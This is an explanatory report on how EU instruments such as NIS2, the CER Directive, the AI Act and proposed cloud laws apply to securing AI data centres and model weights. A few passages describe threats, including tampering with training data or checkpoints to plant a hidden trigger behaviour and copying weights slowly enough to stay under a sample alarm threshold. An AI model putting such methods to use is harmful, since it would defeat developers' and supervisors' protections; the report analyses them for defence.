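# Security requirements for AI data centres under European Union law

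## What has to be protected, and how EU law can require it

An AI data centre is a building or campus whose main load is accelerator chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The European Union has no single law on how to secure one. A company that builds or uses such a site in Europe is subject to several instruments: NIS2, a general cybersecurity directive; the CER Directive, on the resilience of critical entities against sabotage and disasters; the AI Act; and any conditions attached to public funding. Further laws are still proposals. Legislators wrote much of this law with other things in mind, such as hospitals, power grids or office software in the cloud, so it fits AI data centres unevenly.

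### The site and the companies behind it

An AI data centre holds thousands of accelerators in racks of servers, connected by a fast internal network so that they can share one computation. They depend on a grid connection and transformers for power, batteries and generators for outages, and pumps and chillers for cooling. Training a large model keeps the accelerators working in step for weeks. Each computes part of an update and waits for the rest, so a fault in one rack can stall the whole run. Engineers therefore save the model's state at intervals as a "checkpoint" from which they can restart. Faults are less disruptive when a finished model is serving users, because requests can move to other machines or another site.

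A facility operator, a cloud provider and a model developer usually share responsibility for all this. The facility operator runs the building, power and cooling, and controls physical access. It normally has no login on the servers, but its technicians work beside them. It also manages the computers that control power and cooling, which an intruder can attack like any others.

The cloud provider sells computing over a network, from buildings it owns or rents. It installs and maintains the servers, keeps customers' work separate and decides which administrators can reach which machine. How much else it controls depends on the type of service it sells. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) gives the classification that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses. Infrastructure customers get processing, storage or networking and install the operating system themselves.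 Platform services add tools for building and running applications, and application services deliver finished software such as a videoconferencing program. The provider is responsible for more of the security when it supplies more of the software, so a developer that rents bare infrastructure to train a model is responsible for most of the software security itself.

The model developer is the company that trains the model. The AI Act calls it the "provider" of the model, a term that can be confused with the cloud provider. The developer controls the training code, the training data, its researchers' accounts and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

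The developer, the cloud provider and the facility operator may be one company or three. Google trains models on its own cloud in its own buildings. A start-up may rent accelerators from a cloud provider that leases its halls from a facility operator, in which case none of the three sees the whole system. Cost pushes smaller developers towards renting. European Parliament Research points out that a company that doesn't use the cloud has to buy and maintain its own infrastructure, which is expensive and less flexible.

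A legal duty binds a particular company, and several companies may share responsibility for one data centre. If a model developer rents a hall, its duty to protect its weights does not directly bind the facility operator that controls access to the hall. The operator may have its own duty to control access, but that duty need not mention weights. Companies therefore have to pass the requirement on by contract, and a small tenant has little leverage to negotiate such terms with a large landlord.

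### What they can lose, and how

The most familiar loss is service. If the site goes down, so does everything that depends on it, and most older rules on critical infrastructure are meant to prevent this. The next most familiar is customer data, which includes the documents users upload, the questions they put to a model, and the records a business stores.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. One trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies that file has the model and can remove the safeguards its developer built in, and the theft cannot be undone. The original keeps running, so a rule that measures harm by downtime would not count the theft as an incident. Encryption protects weights in storage, but the accelerators normally need them in readable form while the model runs, and protection then depends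 on who can access the machine.

The integrity of a training run also needs protection. Someone who alters the training data, the code or a checkpoint can degrade the model or plant a behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, and the site will appear to run normally throughout. If the developer notices, it can return to a clean checkpoint and lose some weeks of work, but it may not notice. The hardware needs protection too, because it is expensive and slow to replace, and the loss of a power transformer can idle a hall full of undamaged chips.

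A network intrusion threatens service, data, weights and training runs, and an intruder who gets into the cooling controls can also threaten the hardware. Insiders, meaning staff or contractors of any company on site, already have access that an outsider would have to gain. If the substation or fibre cable lies outside the fence, saboteurs can attack it without entering the site. Fire and power loss often involve no malice, so a law that covers only cyberattacks will miss them. Servers, network cards and power converters can arrive with tampered hardware or software before the site's alarms are switched on.

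Foreign legal orders differ from all of these because nobody breaks in. A court or government outside the EU orders a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or stop serving a customer, and the company complies. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission is arguing for its own bill here, and market share measures how many customers are exposed to such orders, not how often they are issued. The risk is still real, and guards and firewalls do not protect against it. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects stored data from disclosure, but it does not prevent a provider from cutting off the service.

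In the same memorandum, the European Commission argues that NIS2 covers technical cybersecurity but not "sovereignty", meaning control over data and continued operation. It considers certification under the existing Cybersecurity Act equally unsuited to addressing sovereignty. If the Commission is right, a facility could satisfy every technical rule in force and still be exposed to orders from abroad.

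### The legal tools

Under the principle of conferral, the EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power to do so. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* explains that every act therefore needs a legal basis in the treaties that matches its field. The treaties give the EU no general power to legislate for Europe's security, so it tends to adopt security rules for companies as rules for the single market.

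Binding EU acts differ mainly in how they come to apply to a company. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains that a regulation applies directly and uniformly in every Member State as soon as it enters into force. The AI Act is one example. A directive sets a result that Member States must achieve and lets them choose the means. Each state must transpose the directive by passing its own law before a deadline, generally within about two years, and the Commission can bring proceedings against a state that fails to do so. NIS2 and the CER Directive are both directives, so facility operators in Poland and Portugal each follow their own country's statute and answer to a national supervisor. The EU institutions can also take decisions, which may bind only those they address, and issue recommendations, which are not binding.

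The Commission sets much of the detail in acts that it adopts under powers from the main law. Delegated acts supplement or amend non-essential parts of that law. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and they can reserve the right to revoke it or to object to a particular act. The AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change the computing threshold that helps to identify the most capable models, without new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

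Implementing acts have the narrower purpose of setting uniform conditions for carrying out a law. National governments provide a check on them, since the Commission must submit each draft to a committee of Member State representatives, a procedure EUR-Lex calls "comitology". Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 (the Implementing Regulation) is an implementing act that details NIS2 duties for data centre, cloud and some other digital providers. It applies directly, so a cloud provider's technical duties are set out in one EU text, while its supervisor and possible fines are set out in national law.

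Legislators can also draw on standards and certification. Standards are technical documents that expert bodies write and companies adopt by choice. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, and the European EN 50600 series covers data centre buildings, including their physical security. A standard gains legal weight when a law refers to it, or when a supervisor accepts it as evidence of compliance. Certification adds an assessment against fixed criteria. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act created a European framework for certifying digital products, services and processes, and an amendment of January 2025 extended it to managed security services, according to the European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*. Certification under this framework is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory.

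The remaining way to require security is through public spending. A ministry that buys cloud services can write security terms into the tender, and a fund that helps to pay for a data centre can attach them to the grant. Such terms can be far stricter than a general law because no one has to accept them. For the same reason, they don't bind a privately financed data centre that sells to private customers.

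### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

EU law can set a minimum standard that Member States may exceed (minimum harmonisation) or a standard that they may not add to (maximum harmonisation). For example, an EU law might require facility operators to check the identity of everyone who enters a server hall. A Member State could also require a criminal record check under minimum harmonisation, but not under maximum harmonisation, even if its government thought the site was highly exposed.

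Whether an EU act sets a minimum standard or a uniform rule depends on its text, not on whether it is a directive or a regulation. The Consumer Rights Directive largely forbids additional national rules, and a regulation can expressly allow them. NIS2 sets a minimum standard, because its Article 5 allows Member States to adopt or keep rules that ensure a higher level of cybersecurity.

Neither approach is plainly better for security. A minimum standard lets a country that faces a serious sabotage threat act on it without waiting for the others, but a company with sites in several countries must then follow several sets of rules. A uniform rule avoids this burden but fixes protection at whatever level the legislators could agree on, which may soon be wrong for a fast-moving technology.

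### Why national security stays with the Member States

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect the essential functions of the state, and adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Intelligence services and armed forces answer to national governments and parliaments, and the Member States have never transferred responsibility for national security to the Union. NIS2, the CER Directive and the AI Act therefore all contain exceptions for national security.

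Common EU rules can govern what a data centre company does, but much less of what a state does. The EU can require an operator to assess the risk of sabotage, but it cannot make an intelligence service disclose what it knows about a planned attack or tell a government which sites deserve armed protection. A government may also judge a supplier too dangerous on evidence that it will not share with other member states, which may then reach the opposite conclusion.

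The reservation has limits. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. EU law can still apply where a state imposes duties on private companies. The EU may regulate AI data centres as commercial sites selling into a single market, but a few of them may also hold model weights that a government regards as a strategic asset, and so as a matter of national security.

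This strain is visible in EU drafting. In CADA, the European Commission refers to protecting "public order", probably with the treaty in mind, and would require Member States themselves to assess which public uses need which grade of cloud service. The 27 Member States could therefore reach different views on when to use the same grades. National governments have also been careful about ENISA. In conclusions of 6 December 2024, the Council of the EU asked the Commission to strengthen the agency's role in cooperation while taking Member States' competences into account.

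### The instruments in December 2026

The deadline for transposing NIS2 passed in October 2024, and the Commission has since proposed to change the directive. Its package of 20 January 2026 contains two bills: CSA2, a regulation to replace the Cybersecurity Act, and a directive amending NIS2. The European Economic and Social Committee's advisory opinion, *Cybersecurity Act*, covers both. CSA2 is still changing and needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which decide on an equal footing under the procedure set out in the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Politico report that governments had dropped the power to designate whole countries as cyber risks.

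The AI Act is in force, and the EU has recently agreed changes to it. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026) lists a May agreement on the amendments, and the Council had given its final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For AI gigafactories, the very large computing sites that the EU plans to co-finance, the legal route is the regulation on EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Ministers approved an update to that regulation in December 2025, as the Czech liaison office CZELO reported in *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December*.

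CADA was still going through the legislature on 18 November 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its briefing. ENISA has been drafting EUCS, the cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services. EUCS had not been adopted when the European Commission published CADA in June, but the Commission promised that work on the scheme would resume.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Party bound | Asset protected |
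|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and the Implementing Regulation | In force; amendment of NIS2 proposed | Facility operators and cloud providers | Service, data and the systems that carry them |
| CER Directive | In force | Critical entities that Member States identify; most duties exempt digital infrastructure | Essential services, against sabotage and disasters |
| AI Act | In force; amended in 2026 | Model developers, for the most capable models | Model weights and the infrastructure that holds them |
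| AI gigafactory funding conditions | Ministers approved the EuroHPC update in December 2025 | Consortia that accept the money | The co-financed site and its computing capacity |
| EUCS | Draft; no adoption as of June 2026 | Cloud providers that seek a certificate | Customer data and service |
| CSA2 | Proposal | Operators in critical sectors, through limits on their suppliers | Hardware and software supply chain |
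| CADA | Proposal | Public-sector buyers and the cloud providers that sell to them | Public bodies' data and continuity of service |

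## NIS2: the cybersecurity duties already in force

NIS2 is the main cybersecurity law that cloud and data centre companies in the EU already have to follow. It applies to 18 sectors, according to ENISA, and its first annex lists cloud and data centre providers under the sectors of "high criticality", alongside energy and health. Some Member States transposed the directive late, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets these providers' technical duties, applies directly.

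### Which data centres fall within scope

NIS2 applies to companies, not to individual buildings. A company is normally in scope if it belongs to a type listed in the directive, is at least medium-sized and operates in the EU. The most relevant types here are providers of data centre services and providers of cloud computing services. Article 6(31) defines a data centre service as one that covers structures for housing, connecting and running IT equipment, along with their power distribution and "environmental control" (mostly cooling). A cloud computing service gives customers remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing that can grow or shrink with their needs.

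The size test comes from a 2003 Commission recommendation. A company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It is large if it has 250 or more staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. The figures of a controlling parent company normally count too. Large cloud and data centre providers are "essential entities" and medium-sized ones are "important entities". Both have the same basic duties, but supervisors watch essential entities more closely and can fine them more.

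The size test suits AI data centres poorly because they employ few people but tie up a great deal of capital. An independent facility operator with 40 staff, €2 billion of buildings and almost no turnover, because its first tenants have only just arrived, counts as small. It would exceed the financial limit only if both its turnover and its balance sheet were above the thresholds. A Member State can still bring it into scope, for example if an interruption of its service could significantly affect public security.

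The operator of a colocation campus rents out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. This clearly fits the definition of a data centre service in Article 6(31). The operator's duties cover the systems it uses for its own operations and services, such as the cooling controls, the door-entry system and the customer portal. They do not cover the tenants' servers, for which each tenant has its own duties if it is in scope.

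A hyperscale cloud region is a group of large data centres that a cloud provider runs as one location. NIS2 covers the provider because it sells cloud computing. Whether it owns the buildings makes little difference, because Article 21 also covers the physical environment of its systems. Long leases are harder to classify. A developer that rents a whole accelerator cluster for three years shares it with nobody, and the capacity hardly changes. The recitals count private clouds as cloud computing, so the provider probably remains a cloud provider. Otherwise it is likely a data centre provider or a "managed service provider", a company that runs IT systems for others, and NIS2 covers both. The classification still matters because it determines which incidents the provider must report.

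The third facility is a model developer's own training site, which serves no outside customer. Recital 35 excludes from "data centre service" any in-house data centre that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Recitals guide how a law is read but aren't binding by themselves. This one fits the definition, however, because a service normally has a recipient. A developer that owns and runs its site and trains only its own models there is therefore not a data centre provider, regardless of the site's size.

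The site may still come into scope because of the developer's other activities. Many developers sell access to their models over the internet, and NIS2 treats software sold as an online service as a form of cloud computing. If such a developer is a cloud provider, Article 21 covers the systems it uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". Training is part of its operations, so the full set of duties would extend to the training site. However, the developer may not count as a cloud provider, because although a chatbot runs on a shared and elastic pool of computing, its users get answers from a model and do not administer any computing resources.

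A developer could also be a "research organisation", a type of entity listed in Annex II of NIS2. Article 6(41) limits this to bodies whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A laboratory that only trains models might qualify, but a company that earns its income mainly from subscriptions might not. Even a very large research organisation is only an important entity unless a Member State designates it as essential. The Implementing Regulation does not apply to research organisations, so the developer would have to follow the general wording of Article 21 as its country has transposed it.

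It is also unclear how recital 35 applies when a developer puts a site into a separate company, as it may do to raise finance. NIS2 binds each legal entity separately. If the new company runs the halls for its parent, it is arguably selling a data centre service to another entity, and the exclusion in recital 35 no longer applies. The definitions contain no rule on services within a corporate group. Two identical training sites could therefore be subject to different duties because their owners structured their companies differently.

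### What providers have to do

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against all hazards and lists ten areas they must cover. The European Commission expanded these areas into an annex of thirteen points, drawing on standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. Twelve concern running secure systems, and the thirteenth covers physical and environmental security. Many requirements apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". A provider that decides not to apply one of these must record its reasons, which an inspector can then challenge.

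The first two points deal with policy and risk. The provider's management body must approve a security policy and review it at least once a year, and at least one person must report directly to that body on security. The provider must also identify its risks, including those from third parties and any single point of failure, which in an AI data centre might be the storage system that feeds every accelerator. For each risk, it must record what it will do, who will do it and why it accepts any remaining risk. It must have these arrangements checked independently by people who have audit skills and do not answer to the managers of the area under review. Point 7 also requires the provider to assess whether its security measures work.

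Incident handling, the third point, depends heavily on logs. Where appropriate, these must record network traffic, administrators' actions, changes to access rights and physical entry to the site. The provider has to protect the logs from tampering and review them. It also has to have a tested procedure for containing an attack and recovering from it. Staff, suppliers and customers need a simple way to report anything suspicious.

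Point 4, on continuity, requires the provider to assess how a severe disruption would affect its business and plan its recovery accordingly. It must keep backups on a separate network and far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site, check their integrity and practise restoring them. For a training run, these duties cover the checkpoints. An integrity check can show that a stored checkpoint has not changed since the provider saved it, but not that it was uncompromised when saved. Each backup is also another copy that could be stolen, which matters more for weights than for most data. The annex addresses this risk only in general terms, by requiring access controls on backups that match the sensitivity of their contents.

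Point 5 sets rules for dealing with suppliers but does not ban any particular supplier. Where appropriate, contracts with direct suppliers must set security requirements, give the provider a right to audit or to see audit reports, and oblige the supplier to report incidents promptly. They must also cover background checks on the supplier's staff and the use of subcontractors. A cloud provider that rents a data hall therefore has to seek these terms from its landlord. The landlord then has contractual duties to the cloud provider as well as its own duties under NIS2. A developer outside NIS2 has no equivalent duty to seek such terms.

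The sixth point, on buying, building and maintaining systems, is the longest. Before buying critical equipment, a provider must set security requirements and have a way to check that the delivered equipment meets them. It must test security patches and install them within a reasonable time, but it may skip a patch if the disadvantages outweigh the benefit and it documents why. Operators of large clusters are likely to use this exception, since patching every machine can require stopping a training run. Providers must also divide their networks into zones and keep the network for administrators separate from the one that carries ordinary work. Outside technicians may connect only on request and for a limited time. This rule directly affects cooling equipment, which manufacturers often maintain remotely.

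Points 8 and 10 concern staff. Everyone needs basic security awareness, and people in sensitive roles need regular training. The provider must decide which roles require a background check and, as far as feasible, complete it before the person starts. The recitals mention checking criminal records and past professional duties, but national employment law limits what a company may ask. Confidentiality duties must continue after an employee leaves.

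Points 11 and 12 of the annex require the provider to give people only the access their work needs and to have administrators use separate accounts with strong authentication. The provider must keep an inventory of its assets, including information, and classify them by how much protection they need. It must also block removable drives by technical means unless there is an organisational reason to use them. This rule is one of the most useful in the annex for protecting model weights that fit on a portable drive, though it was not drafted with AI in mind.

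### From legal text to working controls

Much of this wording doesn't specify what an engineer should configure, so ENISA (2025) published guidance on the annex on 26 June 2025. For each requirement, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025) gives practical advice and examples of evidence that a company could show to a supervisor.

For example, the annex requires providers to review their logs and, where appropriate, to set thresholds that trigger an alarm. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest an alarm when traffic on a port rises more than 50% above normal within ten minutes, or when three accounts lock within fifteen minutes. An engineer can set up these alarms in an afternoon. The evidence would be the settings and records of past alarms.

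The sample threshold would not necessarily catch the theft of a model. Suppose a connection normally carries 10 gigabits per second and an intruder copies two terabytes of weights over it at 1 gigabit per second. The copy takes about four and a half hours and raises traffic by only 10%, far below the threshold. A provider that only copied the sample values would have evidence for its supervisor but little protection against a thief who copies slowly. Moulinos and Theocharidou warn that their figures depend on the environment, and they also recommend anomaly detection and specific monitoring for data theft.

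The rule on administrators' accounts is easier to apply. The annex requires strong authentication, accounts used only for administration, and privileges as narrow as possible. Under the guidance, this means access that expires when the job ends, a fresh login before each privileged session, and a log of everything the administrator does. Administrators should not read email from these accounts. A supervisor can ask for the list of people with such access, the approvals and the logs, and compare the three. At an AI data centre, that list includes many of the people who could copy the model weights.

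Network zones are harder to apply to accelerators. Moulinos and Theocharidou describe degrees of physical separation, from different racks in one room to separate rooms and distant sites, and recommend monitoring traffic at the important internal boundaries. But a firewall between every few racks would severely impair a training run, so it is more sensible to place the boundary around the whole cluster and strictly control what leaves it. The annex allows this, because it ties the zones to the provider's own risk assessment, but does not require it.

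The guidance is not binding, and supervisors may choose their own approach. Moulinos and Theocharidou write that demanding every item of evidence on their lists would be "a very strict approach to supervision". Skadden's *NIS2 Update* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, nevertheless treats the guidance as a statement of what ENISA expects and predicts that many newly regulated companies will have to invest significantly.

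### Cryptography and the post-quantum timetable

Point 9 of the annex requires a policy on cryptography. The provider decides how strongly to encrypt each class of data in storage and in transit, which algorithms and protocols to use, and how to create, store, replace and destroy keys. Where appropriate, it should adopt "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding its systems. It must review the policy at planned intervals in light of the state of the art. The annex names no algorithms and sets no date for retiring any.

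A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms that now protect most internet connections and verify most software updates. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers and should resist such an attack. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a quantum computer exists, so the switch to post-quantum algorithms has to happen well before then.

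The NIS Cooperation Group, in which national authorities work with the Commission and ENISA, set out a timetable in June 2025 in *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. All Member States should have taken first steps, including a national plan, by the end of 2026. High-risk uses should complete the transition by the end of 2030, and medium-risk uses and as many of the remaining systems as feasible by the end of 2035. These dates are recommendations to governments, so they affect a data centre provider only if its supervisor treats them as the state of the art or its customers write them into contracts. The ENISA guidance mentions quantum threats only in passing, as one reason for cryptographic agility.

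On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models and informed the US government first. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, but both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

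A European provider can find out where it uses each algorithm and which ones it could replace quickly, even though it cannot patch an algorithm that nobody has named. The Implementing Regulation requires providers to review their risk assessment at least once a year and whenever risks change significantly. A supervisor could reasonably treat the announcement as such a change.

A thief who records model weights in transit but must wait nine years to read them gains almost nothing, because a model that leads the field in 2026 will probably be worth little by 2035. A weakness that attackers could exploit within a year or two would be much more serious for any developer that sends weights between sites. Forged signatures are also a concern. Servers and accelerators check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the built-in software that starts them up. Manufacturers often fix the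 method of checking in the chip, so replacing the method can mean replacing the hardware.

### Reporting an incident

Article 23 of NIS2 requires a provider to report any significant incident to its national incident response team or supervisor in three stages. The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report, with the likely root cause and the remedies, is due within one month of that notification. Where appropriate, the provider must also tell customers about the incident if it is likely to impair their service.

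The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of a significant incident. According to the recitals of the Implementing Regulation, this happens once an initial assessment has given the provider "a reasonable degree of certainty" that such an incident has occurred, not at the first alarm. The provider must carry out that assessment promptly, but a slow investigation still delays the deadline.

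The European Commission set different thresholds for data centre and cloud providers:

| Event | Data centre provider must report | Cloud provider must report |
|---|---|---|
| Service completely unavailable | At once, whatever the duration | After more than 30 minutes |
| Service partly unavailable | After more than one hour | After more than one hour, if it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller |
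| Suspected malicious action compromises data related to the service | Always | Always |
| Physical access to the data centre compromised | Always | No separate threshold |

Events reportable for both include theft of the provider's own trade secrets, malicious access that could cause severe disruption, and a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Planned maintenance is not reportable.

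Suppose that at 02:00 on Friday 5 March an intruder uses a maintenance contractor's password to enter the cooling controls of a colocation campus and raises the coolant temperature. At 02:40 the accelerators in two halls slow down to prevent overheating. Staff restore normal cooling at 04:10. At 05:00 they find the login in the records and become reasonably certain that someone broke in.

The 90-minute partial outage makes the incident reportable, and the break-in alone would too. The facility operator must send its early warning by 05:00 on Saturday and its notification by 05:00 on Monday. If it files the notification on Monday 8 March, the final report is due by 8 April. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, would let companies file through a single EU entry point. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) shows the proposed changes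 marked up in the directive's text.

A cloud provider renting one of the halls must make its own assessment and count its affected users. A model developer renting the other hall may have lost a day of training, at greater cost than anyone else on the campus, but it has no duty to report if it is outside NIS2.

Suppose the intruder also copied the developer's weights. Weights that a developer keeps secret are very likely trade secrets, so a developer within the Implementing Regulation would have to report the theft even if its service was never disrupted. But the trade-secret threshold covers only the reporting company's own secrets. The facility operator would report the attack on its cooling and might never learn of the theft. If the weights were on rented cloud servers, the cloud provider would probably have to report, because the intruder had maliciously compromised data it stored for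 a customer.

The 5% threshold also works badly for training. It suits a service with many similar customers, such as email. A technical fault could cut one developer off from 10,000 rented accelerators while the provider's thousands of other customers notice nothing. The developer and its researchers would be far below 5% of users, and the service as a whole would still be available. If the provider refunded the rent at €2 per accelerator per hour, it would lose €20,000 an hour and take more than 25 hours to pass €500,000. A day-long failure of one of Europe's larger training runs could therefore go unreported to supervisors.

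### Managers, supervisors and fines

Article 20 requires the management body to approve the company's security measures, oversee their implementation and take training. Member States must ensure that members of that body can be held liable if the company breaches Article 21. National law determines how a court would establish that liability.

Supervisors can inspect an essential entity without any sign of wrongdoing, using random checks, regular audits and security scans, but they act on an important entity only when evidence suggests a breach. Most hyperscale cloud providers and large colocation companies are essential, while a medium-sized operator that rents a single hall to a leading developer may not be inspected until something has gone wrong. Supervisors may also set priorities among essential entities according to risk, so an essential entity will not necessarily be inspected.

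For breaches of Article 21 or of the reporting duties, national law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important entities, whichever is higher in each case. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. Under these minimums, the maximum fine for an essential entity would be €10 million for a colocation company with a turnover of €300 million and €4 billion for a cloud group with a turnover of €200 billion.

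Supervisors can also give binding instructions, order a company to publish its breaches and appoint an officer to monitor it. If an essential entity still does not comply, they can ask a court or other competent body to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it. They can also have its certificates or authorisations suspended, but this threat is weaker for data centres because NIS2 does not require a licence to run one.

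The supervisor with these powers may be in another country. Most companies under NIS2 answer to the Member State where they are established, but cloud and data centre providers answer to the one where they have their "main establishment" in the EU. Under Article 26 (EUR-Lex), this is where the company mostly makes its decisions on cybersecurity risk. If it makes them outside the EU, its main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the establishment with the most employees in the EU. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a Member State where it offers services.

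A provider with campuses in five countries thus deals with one supervisor and avoids five sets of inspections. If a company takes its security decisions in Dublin, the Irish authority supervises its campus in Spain. The Spanish authority can take measures there when the Irish authority requests its help, and it can ask the Irish authority to act. Spain would still bear the local consequences of an attack on the campus. A developer in scope only as a research organisation follows the ordinary rule and is supervised by the state where it is established.

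### Generic rules and model weights

The Implementing Regulation does not mention artificial intelligence, accelerators or model weights. Its annex applies to AI data centres, online marketplaces and social networks alike. Rules this broad arguably give little guidance on protecting model weights, which are among the most valuable files a company owns.

However, the rules are risk-based. Providers must classify their assets by sensitivity and business value, assess the threats to them and choose protection to match. A provider that owns valuable model weights and ranks them below the top class would struggle to defend that choice. The rules on authentication, encryption and backups are stricter for assets in the top class. Some general rules already fit weights well, such as the block on removable drives and the duty to prevent network communication that the provider's operations do not require.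 Had the rules included a list of AI-specific controls in 2024, it might also be outdated by now.

This reply is convincing where one company owns the model weights, runs the machines and falls within the scope of NIS2. It is weaker where the owner of the weights rents space in another company's data centre, because the facility operator classifies its own assets, which do not include a tenant's weights. Article 21 does require the operator to limit the impact of incidents on its customers, but the operator may not know what customers keep on their servers. The tenant does know what is on its servers, but it may have no duties under NIS2.

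The annex also lets each provider set its own tolerance for risk and weigh the cost of a measure against its expected benefit. This works tolerably for downtime, because the provider loses money when its service fails. But if criminals steal a powerful model and strip out its safeguards, much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with anyone at the data centre. Providers must take "societal and economic impact" into account, so a determined supervisor could insist on stronger protection. The supervisor would have little basis for specific demands, though, because the annex does not specify what kind of attacker a site should withstand. Protection against an ordinary criminal gang costs far less than protection against a foreign intelligence service, and two providers could prepare for different attackers and both claim to comply.

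Point 9 also leaves a technical gap. It refers to data in storage and in transit, but weights are most exposed while the accelerators are using them. Some newer accelerators support confidential computing, which can keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the cloud provider's own administrators. Point 9 is worded broadly enough to include this technique, and Article 21 refers to the state of the art, but no provision requires a provider even to consider it.

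The Commission could close part of this gap without a new law. Article 21 of NIS2 lets it set technical requirements for cloud and data centre providers by implementing act, so it could amend the annex to cover weights in use, traffic leaving a training cluster and the type of attacker to plan for. It could adopt similar rules for research organisations. However, an implementing act cannot widen the directive's scope, so a developer's in-house training site that falls outside NIS2 today would remain outside it.

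## Physical protection: the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and four incidents

NIS2 protects computer systems and treats a building as part of their physical environment. The EU adopted it together with the CER Directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), which deals with sabotage, terrorism, accidents and natural disasters. The CER Directive covers eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure, the sector that data centre and cloud providers belong to. But Article 8 exempts this sector from most of the directive's duties, because the legislators considered that NIS2 already covered them.

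### How the CER Directive works in other sectors

The company that runs a city's electricity grid is subject to the full directive if its government identifies it as critical. Each Member State had to assess the risks to its essential services by 17 January 2026, including those arising from one sector's dependence on another. By 17 July 2026 it had to identify its critical entities. A company qualifies if it provides an essential service, has its critical infrastructure in that country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident stopped it. Governments weigh factors such as the number of users and the available alternatives, but the directive sets no numerical thresholds, so two governments could classify similar companies differently.

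Many critical entities have no binding duties under the directive yet, because the duties take effect months after a government identifies a company as critical. The government has one month to notify the company, which then has nine months to assess its own risks. The company's other duties begin ten months after notification. If a government identified a grid company on the last permitted day and notified it on 17 August 2026, the company's risk assessment is due by 17 May 2027 and its protective measures by 17 June 2027.

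Article 13 requires the company to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prevent incidents, protect its premises, limit damage and recover. For premises, it lists fences, barriers, perimeter monitoring, detection equipment and access controls as examples to consider. The company must describe its measures in a resilience plan and appoint a liaison officer for the authorities. When it decides which jobs are critical, it must include the staff of outside contractors.

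Under Article 14, a critical entity can also, in justified cases, ask the authorities to check people who hold sensitive roles or have access to its premises or control systems. An ordinary employer may not have this option. Each Member State sets the conditions, but the check must at least confirm the person's identity and look for relevant criminal offences. Other Member States have ten working days to answer a request for their records.

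A critical entity must report a significant disruption, or an event that could cause one, within 24 hours and, where relevant, send a detailed report within a month. Authorities can inspect sites, order audits and require the entity to fix any problems they find. Member States set the penalties, but unlike NIS2, the directive does not specify how high the maximum fine must be. The Digital Omnibus would amend both this directive and NIS2, according to Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025).

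### What Article 8 removes

Article 8 requires Member States to exempt critical entities in banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from Article 11 and Chapters III, IV and VI. Chapter III covers risk assessments, protective measures, background checks and incident reports, and Chapter VI covers inspections and penalties. Article 11 deals with consultation between governments, and Chapter IV with extra scrutiny of companies that serve six or more Member States. Recital 20 justifies the exemption for digital infrastructure on the ground that the duties in NIS2 are "at least equivalent".

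Governments must still identify critical data centre and cloud providers, include them in the national risk assessment and support them. They must also give these companies the relevant parts of that assessment, from which a facility operator could learn more about local sabotage risks than it could find out alone. Article 8 allows governments to set stricter requirements in national law.

Once a government identifies an operator as critical, NIS2 also applies to it, whatever its size, and classes it as essential. An operator with 40 staff and €2 billion of buildings, for example, would otherwise be too small for NIS2. A developer's in-house training site cannot come into scope this way, because it is not a data centre service under either directive.

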